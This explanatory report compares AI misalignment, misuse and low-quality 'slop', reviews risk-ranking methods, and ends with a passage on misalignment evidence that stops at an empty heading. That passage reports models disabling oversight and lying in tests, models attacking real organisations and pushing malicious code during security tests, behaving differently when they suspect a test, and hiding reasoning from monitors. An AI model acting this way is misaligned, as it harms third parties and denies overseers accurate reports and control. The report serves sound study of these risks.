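# Misalignment, misuse and low-quality AI content: how the three risks are ranked against one another

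## The three risks and where the lines between them run

Researchers, governments and the public disagree about which risk from artificial intelligence (AI) deserves attention first. Most of the disagreement concerns three risks. Misalignment means that an AI system acts on goals its developers and users did not intend. Misuse means that someone deliberately uses AI to cause harm. The gravest form of misuse is weaponisation, which means using AI to make or use weapons or to mount cyberattacks. Low-quality AI content, which most people now call slop, is AI-generated text, images, video, music or code that people publish in quantity with little care for its worth or accuracy.

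Any ranking of the three risks depends on how they are defined. For example, low-quality AI content, or slop, looks like a serious risk if it includes every deepfake (a realistic fake image, video or voice of a real person), but more like a nuisance if deepfakes count as misuse.

### A case of each

Misuse is the easiest to recognise. In November 2025 an AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80 to 90 per cent of the work in a computer intrusion, with humans stepping in only at critical decision points. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites the case. The harm came from the user, since someone with better intentions could have used much the same model capabilities to test the defences of their own network.

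Misalignment is a problem that originates in the AI system itself. Bengio and colleagues describe laboratory tests in which researchers gave models a goal and told them to achieve it "at all costs". Models disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and, when the researchers confronted them, made false statements about what they had done. The example is imperfect because the phrase "at all costs" partly invited this behavior, and nobody outside the laboratory was harmed. Still, the researchers had not asked for the sabotage or the false statements.

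As an example of slop, the software developer Simon Willison (2024), in *Slop is the new name for unwanted AI-generated content*, cites an AI-generated Microsoft travel guide that listed the Ottawa Food Bank as a must-see sight. Nobody meant any harm, and the software had no hidden aim. Anyone who read the page before publication could have caught the error. One such entry does little damage, but the harm grows when readers have to sort through large volumes of such output.

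### What "slop" means

"Slop" meant soft mud in the 1700s, food waste in the 1800s and later rubbish in general, according to Merriam-Webster's *2025 Word of the Year* (2025). Its AI sense seems to have arisen in reaction to the image generators of 2022. In June 2024, the linguist Adam Aleksic thought the word had promise but had not yet reached a broad audience (The Star, 2024). Eighteen months later, Merriam-Webster made it the word of the year, and Axios's *"Slop" to the top* (2025) noted that The Economist had made the same choice.

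Merriam-Webster's editors define slop as "digital content of low quality", usually produced in quantity with AI. The definition doesn't mention intent, so the editors' examples include propaganda and realistic fake news as well as talking cats and junk books.

Willison's test is narrower and concerns conduct. He uses language models constantly in his own work, and he argues that plenty of AI-generated content is not slop, just as plenty of promotional email is not spam. It becomes slop when it is "mindlessly generated and thrust upon someone who didn't ask for it". His weblog now shortens this to content that is both unrequested and unreviewed. An AI-drafted article that a person has checked and put their name to passes his test, even if it is dull. A 2026 entry on the same weblog describes a case that fails it. People who find a fault in a piece of software have a model reword their report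 before they send it to the maintainers. The report then contains a real problem mixed in with many confident and mostly wrong guesses about its cause. Those people mean well, and so may people who produce AI-written research that is plausible but wrong.

Willison wants a name for the practice because, as he argued in May 2024, the word "spam" helped people see unwanted marketing messages as bad behaviour. The web developer Baldur Bjarnason objects that the public already calls unwanted AI-generated content "AI", and that a separate term shields the technology from its reputation. He may well be right about how people talk, but anyone who wants to weigh slop against other risks needs to distinguish checked work from unchecked work, and the word "AI" covers both.

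### Disinformation and ordinary errors

Disinformation is falsehood that someone spreads to deceive, and using AI for it is misuse. The same fake photograph of a flood is slop if a page owner posts it for advertising revenue, indifferent to whether anyone believes it, and disinformation if a campaigner posts it to discredit a government. The purpose is not visible in the picture, so a count of fake AI images cannot show how much of either there is. Sexual deepfakes are easier to classify, because making a pornographic video of a real person without consent is misuse however crude the result. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that 96 per cent of deepfake videos are pornographic.

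Errors in a chatbot's answers are also different from slop. Models sometimes "hallucinate", meaning they present fabricated information confidently, such as a court precedent that does not exist. If a lawyer asks a question and gets a wrong answer, that is a failure of reliability. Such answers become slop when people publish them in bulk without reading them.

In a well-known case from 2024, Google suggested adding glue to a pizza to make the cheese stick. This answer can reasonably be called either slop or a mistake. The New York Times called it slop in *First Came 'Spam.' Now, With A.I., We've Got 'Slop'*. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, treats it as a mistake, on the grounds that the system failed to recognise sarcasm. "Mistake" describes how the false sentence came about, while "slop" describes how it reached people, in search results that no editor had checked first.

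### How the main classifications divide the field

The DeepMind label comes from *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, here a system that matches the top one per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The paper covers only incidents severe enough to significantly harm humanity, and it sorts their causes into four areas. In misuse, the user instructs the system to cause harm against the developer's intent. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. A mistake is harm that the system did not know would follow. For example, an AI agent running a power grid might overload a transmission line because it has no information that the line needs maintenance. Structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems,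 where changing one person's behaviour or one system's design would not have prevented the harm.

Shah and colleagues give "knowingly" a technical meaning. The harm must have an intrinsic reason, a factor that the system could in principle predict and that is therefore present in the system or its training. Misalignment in this sense doesn't require anything like rebellion. A model that agrees with whatever the user thinks because human raters rewarded agreement during training is misaligned, and so is a loan-scoring system biased against a minority. If a model tells a joke about death to someone at a funeral and had no way of learning where the user was, that is a mistake rather than misalignment.

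Bengio and colleagues call a system misaligned when its goals conflict with the intentions of developers, users "or society more broadly". Read literally, the last phrase includes a system that faithfully serves a criminal, which Shah and colleagues would classify as misuse. The DeepMind definition of misuse covers only harm that goes against the developer's intent, so it excludes a government that builds a system in order to do harm. Two experts who rank "misalignment" against "misuse" may therefore be ranking different things.

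The *International AI Safety Report* itself has three categories. Malicious use covers criminal uses of AI-generated content, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions cover unreliable systems and loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Systemic risks come from the wide deployment of AI across society, and the 2026 edition deals with two of them, effects on the labour market and on human autonomy. (The European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently, for large-scale harm from general-purpose models.)

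| Case | Shah and colleagues | Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker automates an intrusion | Misuse | Malicious use |
| A model disables its oversight | Misalignment | Malfunctions, under loss of control |
| A chatbot gives a wrong answer | Mistake | Malfunctions, under reliability |
| A fraudster clones a voice | Misuse | Malicious use |
| Poor AI content fills the web | Structural risk, out of scope | No heading of its own |

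Neither scheme has a clear category for slop. Shah and colleagues come closest in their examples of structural risk, such as AI-generated entertainment that distracts people from more genuine pursuits, and a world in which most information comes from AI and people no longer know what to trust. They add that such problems may or may not count as severe, and they leave the whole area to others. The international report treats AI-generated content mainly as a tool for fraud, blackmail and manipulation, and covers wrong answers under reliability. Neither heading covers huge quantities of harmless-looking junk, probably because Bengio and colleagues confine themselves to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and filling a website with bad travel guides doesn't require a frontier model.

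Neither group claims that its categories never overlap. Bengio and colleagues also warn that a risk's inclusion does not mean it is likely or severe. The textbook chapter *Risk Decomposition* classifies risks separately by who is responsible (misuse, misalignment or systemic risk) and by how bad the outcome is. In that scheme, any of the causes can lead to a global catastrophe. Ranking the risks in a more detailed list, such as the 24 from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, still requires a separate judgement of severity.

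### Objections to the division

Richard Ngo, who did the underlying work at OpenAI, proposed dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment in a short talk, *Reframing AGI Threat Models*. He argued that while AI systems were tools, it made sense to ask whether the tool or its user was at fault. Once they act as agents, he said, misusing one mostly means telling it to do something harmful on its own, and what follows looks much the same as if it had acted unprompted.

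Ngo gave a technical and a political argument. The technical argument is that defences against misuse and misalignment are similar. Monitoring models takes much the same machinery as monitoring users, and checking whether a model will suddenly switch to a hidden policy is close to checking it for a backdoor, a planted trigger that sets off behaviour its owner does not expect. The political argument is that who the actor is matters more than whether the threat is called misuse or misalignment. Openly released models look dangerous if terrorists might use them to build a bioweapon, but if the likely builders are states, which will have the models anyway, open release might help the defenders. Ngo would group the threats as "misaligned coalitions", groups of humans and AIs that try to seize power illegitimately, and would mostly not ask who is in charge inside them.

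Backdoors are a clear example of his point. A person who secretly trains a hidden objective into someone else's model has committed misuse, and the result is a misaligned system. But his frame doesn't cover slop, because the publisher of a junk travel guide is not trying to seize anything.

David Krueger raises a different objection to the categories in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), arguing that most existential risk from AI (risk to humanity's survival or long-term future) is structural, like climate change. He thinks "accident", the usual word at the time for unintended harm, excuses careless developers too easily, and "misuse" suggests a villain, when almost nobody wants to destroy the world. He expects instead that somewhat selfish people will accept a little extra risk to everyone in return for a large gain to themselves. The structural perspective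 goes back to a 2019 Lawfare essay by Zwetsloot and Dafoe, who pointed out that AI's possible effects on the stability of nuclear deterrence fit neither category.

Commenters on Krueger's post defended the old distinction between accident and misuse. They said it is natural to ask whether the people who switched on a disastrous system wanted the disaster, and that newcomers tend to assume all talk of AI catastrophe is about villains unless someone explains the distinction. One added that calling a disaster "structural" can also excuse people, and that the public blames Boeing for the 737 MAX crashes even though they are called accidents. Krueger conceded that it is worth pointing out that AI can get out of control without anyone misusing it, but he held to his main complaint, that people treat accident and misuse as the only options. His account of motives fits slop fairly well, although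 he was not writing about it, because each publisher saves a little effort and makes things worse for everyone who reads or searches.

The best reason to separate the risks is that they need different remedies. Shah and colleagues group risks this way, and say that their areas are "not a categorization". Against misuse, a developer restricts access to dangerous capabilities, trains models to refuse harmful requests and protects them from theft. Against misalignment, the developer needs better ways to oversee and train the model, because teaching it to refuse criminals doesn't help if its own goals are wrong. Testing and staged release deal with most mistakes, while structural risks require new norms and institutions that no single company can supply. Slop needs the same kind of remedy as structural risks, because a model has no reason to refuse an innocent request such as one for a travel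 guide. Willison proposes a rule that people should not publish slop.

Reducing one risk can even increase the other. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current techniques for aligning AI plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, because a system that reliably does what people want will also do it for people who want something terrible. They think alignment methods without this side effect are possible in principle. If they are right about current methods, Ngo's merger would hide a real trade-off in how developers train models. The merger is easier to defend for monitoring and access controls, which Shah and colleagues themselves recommend against both risks.

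### Four meanings of "priority"

Saying that a risk comes first, or should, can mean four things. The first is worry, or which risk people fear most or judge most serious when surveyed. The second is research effort, or how many people work on a problem and how many papers they produce. The third is spending, which differs from research effort because companies, governments and charities also pay for security staff, content filters and public campaigns that involve no research. The fourth is legal duty, or what the law requires developers, publishers or users to do.

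How serious a risk seems, how much is done about it and how much public attention it gets do not always match. Shah and colleagues call the structural problems serious but do not work on them, because a developer can do little about them alone. They also set mistakes aside, because ordinary safety engineering already handles most of them. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts find human extinction through loss of control plausible, yet when they wrote, most of what developers did to manage AI risks was voluntary, and only a few jurisdictions had begun to make any of it law. "Slop" was Merriam-Webster's word of the year, but Bengio and colleagues' report has no heading for it. Public attention to slop is also a poor measure of worry, since the dictionary's editors found the word more mocking than fearful.

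Spending may not match any of the other three. A search company might spend heavily on filtering out low-quality content because it drives customers away, even if no employee thinks it is the gravest danger AI poses. Legal duty favours risks with a culprit. Fraud was a crime long before voice cloning, so existing law already applies to misuse, whereas publishing a careless travel guide is not generally an offence.

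## How a ranking of risks is calculated and why methods disagree

Most rankings by seriousness start from expected harm, even when nobody writes the sum down. An analyst lists the possible outcomes of a risk, multiplies the size of each by its probability, and adds up the results:

expected harm = (p₁ × h₁) + (p₂ × h₂) + … + (pₙ × hₙ)

Here p is the probability of an outcome and h is the harm it would do. Suppose a risk has a 50 per cent chance of causing a loss of 1 billion dollars and a 1 per cent chance of causing a loss of 500 billion. The more likely outcome adds 0.5 billion dollars to the sum and the less likely one adds 5 billion, so the expected harm is 5.5 billion dollars. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends a similar definition of risk for AI, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. The definition comes from ISO/IEC Guide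 51, on which many product-safety standards are based.

Turning these sizes into priorities requires a further rule. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 experts, takes its rule from ISO 31000, the risk-management standard of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It interprets the standard as saying that organisations should rank risks by likelihood-weighted impact and then allocate effort in proportion to expected harm. The standard itself, ISO's *Risk management* (2018), contains no formula or rule of proportion and leaves each organisation to set its own criteria. It defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which can be good or bad. It also deals with risks that an organisation itself faces, whereas the worst harms from AI would mostly fall on other people.

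### Small chances of enormous losses

In the example above, the outcome with a 1 per cent chance supplied more than nine tenths of the total. An unlikely outcome dominates the sum whenever its harm is large enough to outweigh its low probability, and irreversible losses are especially large. A country can recover from a financial crash within years, whereas the loss from human extinction would continue through every later year, and nobody would be left to learn from the mistake.

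In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) proposes a rule for public debate that the worse a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. For a technology that might threaten the species, he suggests commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit on the risk that can be ignored. Someone who wants to dismiss the danger therefore needs to be far more certain than someone who wants to keep looking into it. Price's rule determines which risks deserve attention but not how to rank them.

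The extreme outcome can dominate the calculation even under modest assumptions. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) values a human life at 10 million dollars, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth 100,000 dollars to each person, more than a year's economic output per head. In most of the scenarios he models, this justifies spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year on reducing AI's existential risk, even if the welfare of future generations is given no weight. A growth model in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), whose title refers to the probability of an AI catastrophe, gives a similar result. Even if advanced AI raised economic growth to 30 per cent a year, a planner acting for everyone should accept it only if the one-off risk of extinction were below 0.28 per cent.

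### Do guesses decide the result?

Sums of this kind can also lead to conclusions that few people accept. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) is about whether a court should stop a particle accelerator that might destroy the Earth. One of its calculations values each life at 5 million dollars, so the extinction of 6 billion people would be a loss of 30 quadrillion dollars. If a judge allows a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, the expected loss is 30 billion dollars, and the "one in a million" may be only a guess. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) cites a more extreme sum by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who gives a 1 per cent chance to an estimate that the future could hold 10⁵² human lives. On that basis, reducing the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth far more than saving a billion people.

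Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. An unarmed mugger asks for a wallet and promises an enormous reward tomorrow in return. However unlikely the promise is, the mugger can name a reward so large that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) describes the danger as a mass of far-fetched, high-stakes hypotheses that make rational decisions impossible.

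Price answers that the estimates people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny, so Pascal's mugging does not arise. He also points out that guessed probabilities are normal in risk management, and that decision-makers cannot avoid them because doing nothing is also a decision. After the Space Shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, NASA's managers told investigators they had aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches. Engineers put the real figure at about 1 in 100. Neither number came from a large statistical trial, but the gap between them was a good reason to examine the shuttle more closely.

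A ranking can be useful even when the probabilities behind it are guesses. A hypothetical disaster that would kill a billion people ranks above a harm certain to kill a million, by expected deaths, if the disaster's probability is above 0.1 per cent. People who put it at 1 per cent and people who put it at 10 per cent can therefore agree on the ranking, and a sceptic has to argue for a figure below 0.1 per cent.

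Guessed probabilities make a ranking less reliable when both risks have catastrophic outcomes. If misaligned AI and an AI-assisted pandemic could each kill a billion people, the one guessed to be more likely ranks first, and Saeri and colleagues found that experts differ sharply on how probable catastrophe is. The argument from extreme outcomes can justify ranking misalignment and weaponisation above slop, but it gives little basis for deciding which of those two comes first.

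*Exceeding Expectations* proposes a rule based on stochastic dominance instead of adding up probability-weighted values. One option dominates another if it offers at least as good a chance of reaching each level of outcome and a better chance of reaching at least one. The paper argues that, under plausible conditions, this rule keeps most of the ordinary advice of expected value and handles tiny chances of astronomical payoffs better.

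Regulators of dangerous industries usually set limits instead. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) gives the American limit for failures that would stop an aircraft from flying and landing safely as one in a billion per flight-hour. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) explains that an average is a poor guide to rare disasters because a system that performs very well on average can still have rare, terrible failures. Nuclear regulators therefore require several layers of protection and an explicit analysis of uncertainty, rather than a single best estimate.

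AI companies also set limits, but mostly based on what a model can do. When a model reaches a given level of capability, the company applies extra safeguards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* objects that capability is only a proxy for risk, since harm also depends on who tries to use the model and what defences they meet.

### Averaged scores and risk matrices

Survey respondents often score risks instead of estimating deaths or dollars, and averaging their scores can reverse a ranking. Consider two invented risks on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Risk A has an 80 per cent chance of being level 1 and a 20 per cent chance of being level 5, while Risk B is certain to be level 3. Suppose, as in the survey by Saeri and colleagues, that level 3 means a loss of 1 million to 100 million dollars and level 5 a loss of at least 100 billion. Risk B then has the higher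 average score, 3 against 1.8, but Risk A has the higher expected loss, at least 20 billion dollars against at most 100 million.

| | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | (0.8 × 1) + (0.2 × 5) = 1.8 | 3 |
| Expected loss | at least 0.2 × $100 billion = $20 billion | at most $100 million |

B has the higher mean score, but A's expected loss is at least 200 times as large.

The reason is that the levels are only ranks. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, explains that such a scale records only which of two things is greater, so adding or multiplying its numbers has no defined meaning. In this example, each step up the scale adds one to the score but represents a loss about a hundred times larger, or more. Averaging the scores is therefore rather like averaging the number of zeros in each loss. Level 5, the top of the scale, also has no upper limit,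 so a disaster that kills 2 million people gets the same score as human extinction. Saeri and colleagues partly avoid the averaging problem by also reporting the probability of level 5 on its own.

Risk matrices have similar faults. A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other, with cells labelled "low", "medium", "high" or similar. The British government's National Risk Register uses one, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI accepts them. Krisper repeats an example of two fuel leaks rated on an American military matrix. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and the other 10 pounds once a week. Both count as frequent, so the matrix ranks the 10-pound leak higher because each spill is worse. Yet the one-ounce leak adds up to 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much.

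The best-known criticism is Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), which showed that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases fewer than one in ten. If frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe, a matrix can lead to decisions that are worse than random. The three AI risks look much like this, because low-quality AI content is common and mostly mild, while a permanent loss of control has never happened and could kill everyone. Cox also argues that people cannot use a matrix's categories to decide how to divide a budget.

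Krisper would replace matrices with numerical ranges and probability distributions. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out six steps for doing this for AI risks and applies them to cyberattacks. Numbers make disagreements easier to see, because two analysts who both say "high" may mean quite different things. But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that numerical scores can hide uncertainty and create a false sense of precision, particularly when people use them to allocate money or to compare different kinds of risk, as a ranking of misalignment, misuse and slop must do. A range with its assumptions stated is probably the best available compromise.

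### Deaths, money and harms without a price

Adding up harms requires a common unit, and any exchange rate between deaths and money is a value judgement. Saeri and colleagues set the threshold for catastrophe at more than a million deaths or 100 billion dollars in losses, which implies about 100,000 dollars per death. Jones uses a value a hundred times higher, which would make a million deaths equivalent to a loss of 10 trillion dollars. The lower value moves financial disasters up the ranking relative to lethal ones.

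Many harms have no market price, so Saeri and colleagues describe their severity in words and place global democratic collapse at the same top level as a million deaths. They concede that the same level may not mean equal severity for different kinds of harm. Authoritarian lock-in, a dictatorship that nobody can remove, might belong closer to 100 million deaths.

According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, cost-benefit analysis also struggles with effects on public goods and with harms that nobody can quantify, and discrimination is hard to capture even on a rough scale. An analyst who leaves such harms out in effect values them at zero. Much of the damage from low-quality AI content is hard to quantify. An analyst could use wages to value the hours people spend sorting through it, but there is no obvious figure for readers' loss of trust in what they find online.

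### The time horizon

A longer period gives rare events more chances to happen. A disaster with a 0.5 per cent chance each year has about a 1 per cent chance of happening within two years and about a 22 per cent chance within fifty. Discounting counteracts this by giving later harms less weight. At 3 per cent a year, the rate in *The Economics of p(doom)*, a harm fifty years away counts for less than a quarter as much as the same harm today.

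A risk's rank can depend heavily on the time horizon. For the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026*, more than 1,300 leaders and experts rated the severity of global risks. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranked 30th over two years and 5th over ten, while misinformation and disinformation ranked 2nd and 4th. The Forum suggests that respondents may have ranked AI low over two years because they think its dangers are still distant, or because they count them under other headings, such as armed conflict or misinformation.

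The wording of the question also affected AI's rank. When the World Economic Forum asked which risk was most likely to trigger a global crisis in 2026, AI came eighth, even though this question had the shortest horizon. The survey cannot show where low-quality AI content ranks, because its category for false information also includes deliberate disinformation and falsehoods unrelated to AI.

Saeri and colleagues chose five years as a compromise. They wanted a period short enough for experts to draw on visible trends, but long enough to allow for sudden advances in AI.

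### Tractability and neglectedness

The largest risk is not always the best one to spend money on. The best choice also depends on how tractable each risk is, meaning how much a given amount of extra effort would reduce it, and how neglected it is, meaning how little effort it already receives.

Suppose one risk has a size of 100 units of harm and another has a size of 20. A million dollars would reduce the larger risk by 0.1 per cent, or 0.1 units, and the smaller risk by 1 per cent, or 0.2 units. The smaller risk should therefore get the money first. If effort were instead proportional to expected harm, as in Saeri and colleagues' reading of ISO 31000, five sixths of the budget would go to the larger risk. ISO itself comes closer to the first approach, since it tells organisations to balance the benefits of a measure against its cost and effort.

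The smaller risk would not stay ahead indefinitely, because early money usually pays for the easiest improvements. Once a further million reduces the smaller risk by only 0.4 per cent, or 0.08 units, the money is better spent on the larger risk. Neglectedness matters mainly because a problem that few people have worked on may still have cheap improvements left. But it is only a clue, since people sometimes neglect a problem because nobody knows how to make progress on it.

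For AI, the evidence on both points is thin. *The Economics of p(doom)* cites an estimate that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications are about safety. It also calculates that society should be willing to give up at least 10 per cent of consumption every year to avoid the danger, even on estimates at the bottom of the range among AI experts. The calculation assumes that the payment removes the risk entirely, so it measures what eliminating the risk would be worth, not whether spending could achieve it. Jones's figures also depend on how well the spending works, and Saeri and colleagues did not ask their experts how tractable each risk was.

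### Which risk each choice favours

Misalignment ranks highest when a method uses a long time horizon, sets no upper limit on severity and gives irreversible losses their full weight. The worst feared outcome is a permanent loss of control, and much of the harm would come in the years that follow. Misalignment ranks low under methods that rely on past frequencies because, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes, loss of control has no relevant historical data. Averaging scores can also lower its rank when an assessor thinks that misalignment, much like risk A, will probably come to nothing but might be catastrophic.

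Misuse ranks higher under methods that favour measurable risks. Fraud and cyberattacks happen often enough to leave records, and an analyst can estimate how AI changes the cost or success of an attack. Capability thresholds also favour misuse, since a test can show whether a model can help with a weapon or an intrusion. If a method places a low monetary value on human life, financial losses from misuse count for more, while the extreme harm possible from weaponisation keeps misuse significant in an expected-harm calculation. Misuse drops most when a method counts only uplift, meaning what AI adds to an attacker's chance of success beyond other available tools.

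Slop looks worst over short horizons and on averaged scores because its harm, much like that of risk B, is already happening and is moderate rather than catastrophic. It almost drops out of the ranking under a catastrophe threshold, or under the common practice of judging each new model by how much risk it adds to what already exists. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* compares the latter practice to boiling a frog, since the total risk can keep rising while every step looks acceptable. Accounting for tractability could still move slop up the list of spending priorities, if filters or publishing rules turned out to remove much of it cheaply.

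## Misalignment: evidence and the case for and against putting it first

No AI system has permanently escaped human control, so researchers can't estimate the probability of this from past cases. They estimate it indirectly by testing how models behave, studying how training produces that behaviour, and asking whether a misbehaving model could get past its safeguards. This evidence grew quickly in 2026, and both sides of the debate over whether to put misalignment first now cite it.

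### Assessing a catastrophe that has not happened

In a behaviour test, researchers give a model a task together with an opportunity to misbehave, such as a password it has no permission to use, and count how often it takes the opportunity. These tests are easy to repeat, but they cover only situations researchers thought of and are informative only if the model behaves the same way outside the test. Researchers also look for causes of misalignment by examining how a model was trained, and sometimes design a training process adversarially to see whether it produces hidden misalignment.

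Companies combine such results in risk reports. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) put the risk of misaligned actions contributing substantially to a later catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". In March 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, came to much the same view of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, although its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* found several of the company's supporting claims weak. By August, Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk from "very low" to "low".

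Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) derives the August rating from eight claims about capability, tendencies and safeguards. Roughly, a catastrophe requires a model with harmful goals, the ability to pursue them unnoticed, and safeguards that fail to stop it. To use invented figures, suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a model has such goals, a 10 per cent chance that it could then hide them, and a 20 per cent chance that the safeguards would then fail. Multiplying these gives a 0.1 per cent chance of all three.

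The calculation is valid only if each figure assumes that the earlier conditions hold. A model that can hide its goals from testers can probably also fool the software that monitors it. If the second and third figures are 50 and 60 per cent, the product is 1.5 per cent, fifteen times as high. Much of the debate over risk reports concerns whether the separate safeguards could all fail for the same reason.

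Anthropic considers its safeguards "likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from misalignment it already knows about, but only "somewhat likely" to do so if a model has severe, undetected misalignment that runs through all its behaviour. Its low rating of the risk therefore depends heavily on the claim that such hidden misalignment is very unlikely. Anthropic supports this claim with its experience of earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, a review of how it trained the current models, and tests of the finished models. It treats the experiments and the training review as showing only that hidden misalignment is "somewhat unlikely".

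### What the tests and incidents of 2026 found

In a 2026 security test, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a British government research body, asked Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, which was standard in their cyber tests at the time, and had switched off the safeguards that come with publicly released models. In nine of 43 runs, or about 21 per cent, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes one case in which the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Both Anthropic and UK AISI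 found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested.

Four further incidents are harder to interpret. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged, and found no other case as severe.

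A model that attacks what it believes is a simulated target has not necessarily shown bad intentions. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that such incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", but it later retreated from the letter, according to a critic's list in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The misconfiguration cannot explain the UK AISI runs, because internet access was part of their design.

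More than one company has had this problem. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) report in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that OpenAI's agents got out onto the internet in the spring and were hacking other companies by July. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (So8res) are not neutral, since they have argued for years that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. But OpenAI and Hugging Face, one of the affected companies, have both published accounts of the July attack.

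### When models recognise a test

Models newer than Mythos 5 have behaved better in tests. Anthropic may have trained them better, or they may more often recognize that they could be in a test (called evaluation awareness) and behave well because of it. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about which explains the improvement.

Evaluation awareness is now common. In a result accompanying its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), UK AISI found that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. For an earlier model, Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported evaluation awareness in about 29 per cent of transcripts from its main set of behaviour tests. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control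 Risk*, that model's rate rose sharply in the scenarios that matter most for loss of control, such as those about resisting shutdown.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines a stricter measure that Anthropic also uses. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal states reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model's awareness of being tested is connected to a concrete choice it made. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

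| Model | Share | What counted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | about 29% | It privately considered that it might be in a test | Institute for Security and Technology |
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% | Awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice | cheema |
| Mythos 5.2, pre-release | 96% | It considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation | UK AISI |

These three figures come from different tests and use different definitions, so they do not form a trend. The rise from 32 to 43 per cent is the only comparison of models on the same measure.

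Awareness would be harmless if models behaved the same way whether or not they suspected a test, and Anthropic asks Claude to do this in its written principles. But cheema points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, in direction or size. The effect could be large. A model that suspected a test in 96 of 100 runs and behaved perfectly in all of them, but misbehaved in three of the other four, would have an overall misbehaviour rate of 3 per cent and a rate of 75 per cent when it believed the situation was real. Nobody has shown that any model behaves like this, but a low overall rate cannot rule it out.

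Anthropic accepts that Mythos 5.2's suspicions make its real-world behaviour harder to predict. OpenAI reports the same difficulty with its newer models, so it also monitors them during training and internal use and runs separate AI agents that look for misbehaviour, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Monitoring real work avoids the problem of artificial tests, but it only helps if the monitors can catch the misbehaviour that matters.

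The evidence on whether a misaligned AI could evade monitoring is mixed. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the notes and brainstorming behind the attack. An AI agent usually plans in written reasoning that a monitor can read, so METR (2026) concluded in its June progress report that current models would find it very hard to do the same.

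That protection may not last. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let monitors catch an agent misbehaving are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected when they set out the problem in May. Training can contribute to this, because a model penalised for suspicious reasoning may learn to leave the reasoning out while still misbehaving. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists grading pressure on models' reasoning among several problems in Anthropic's training.

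### METR's review of October 2026

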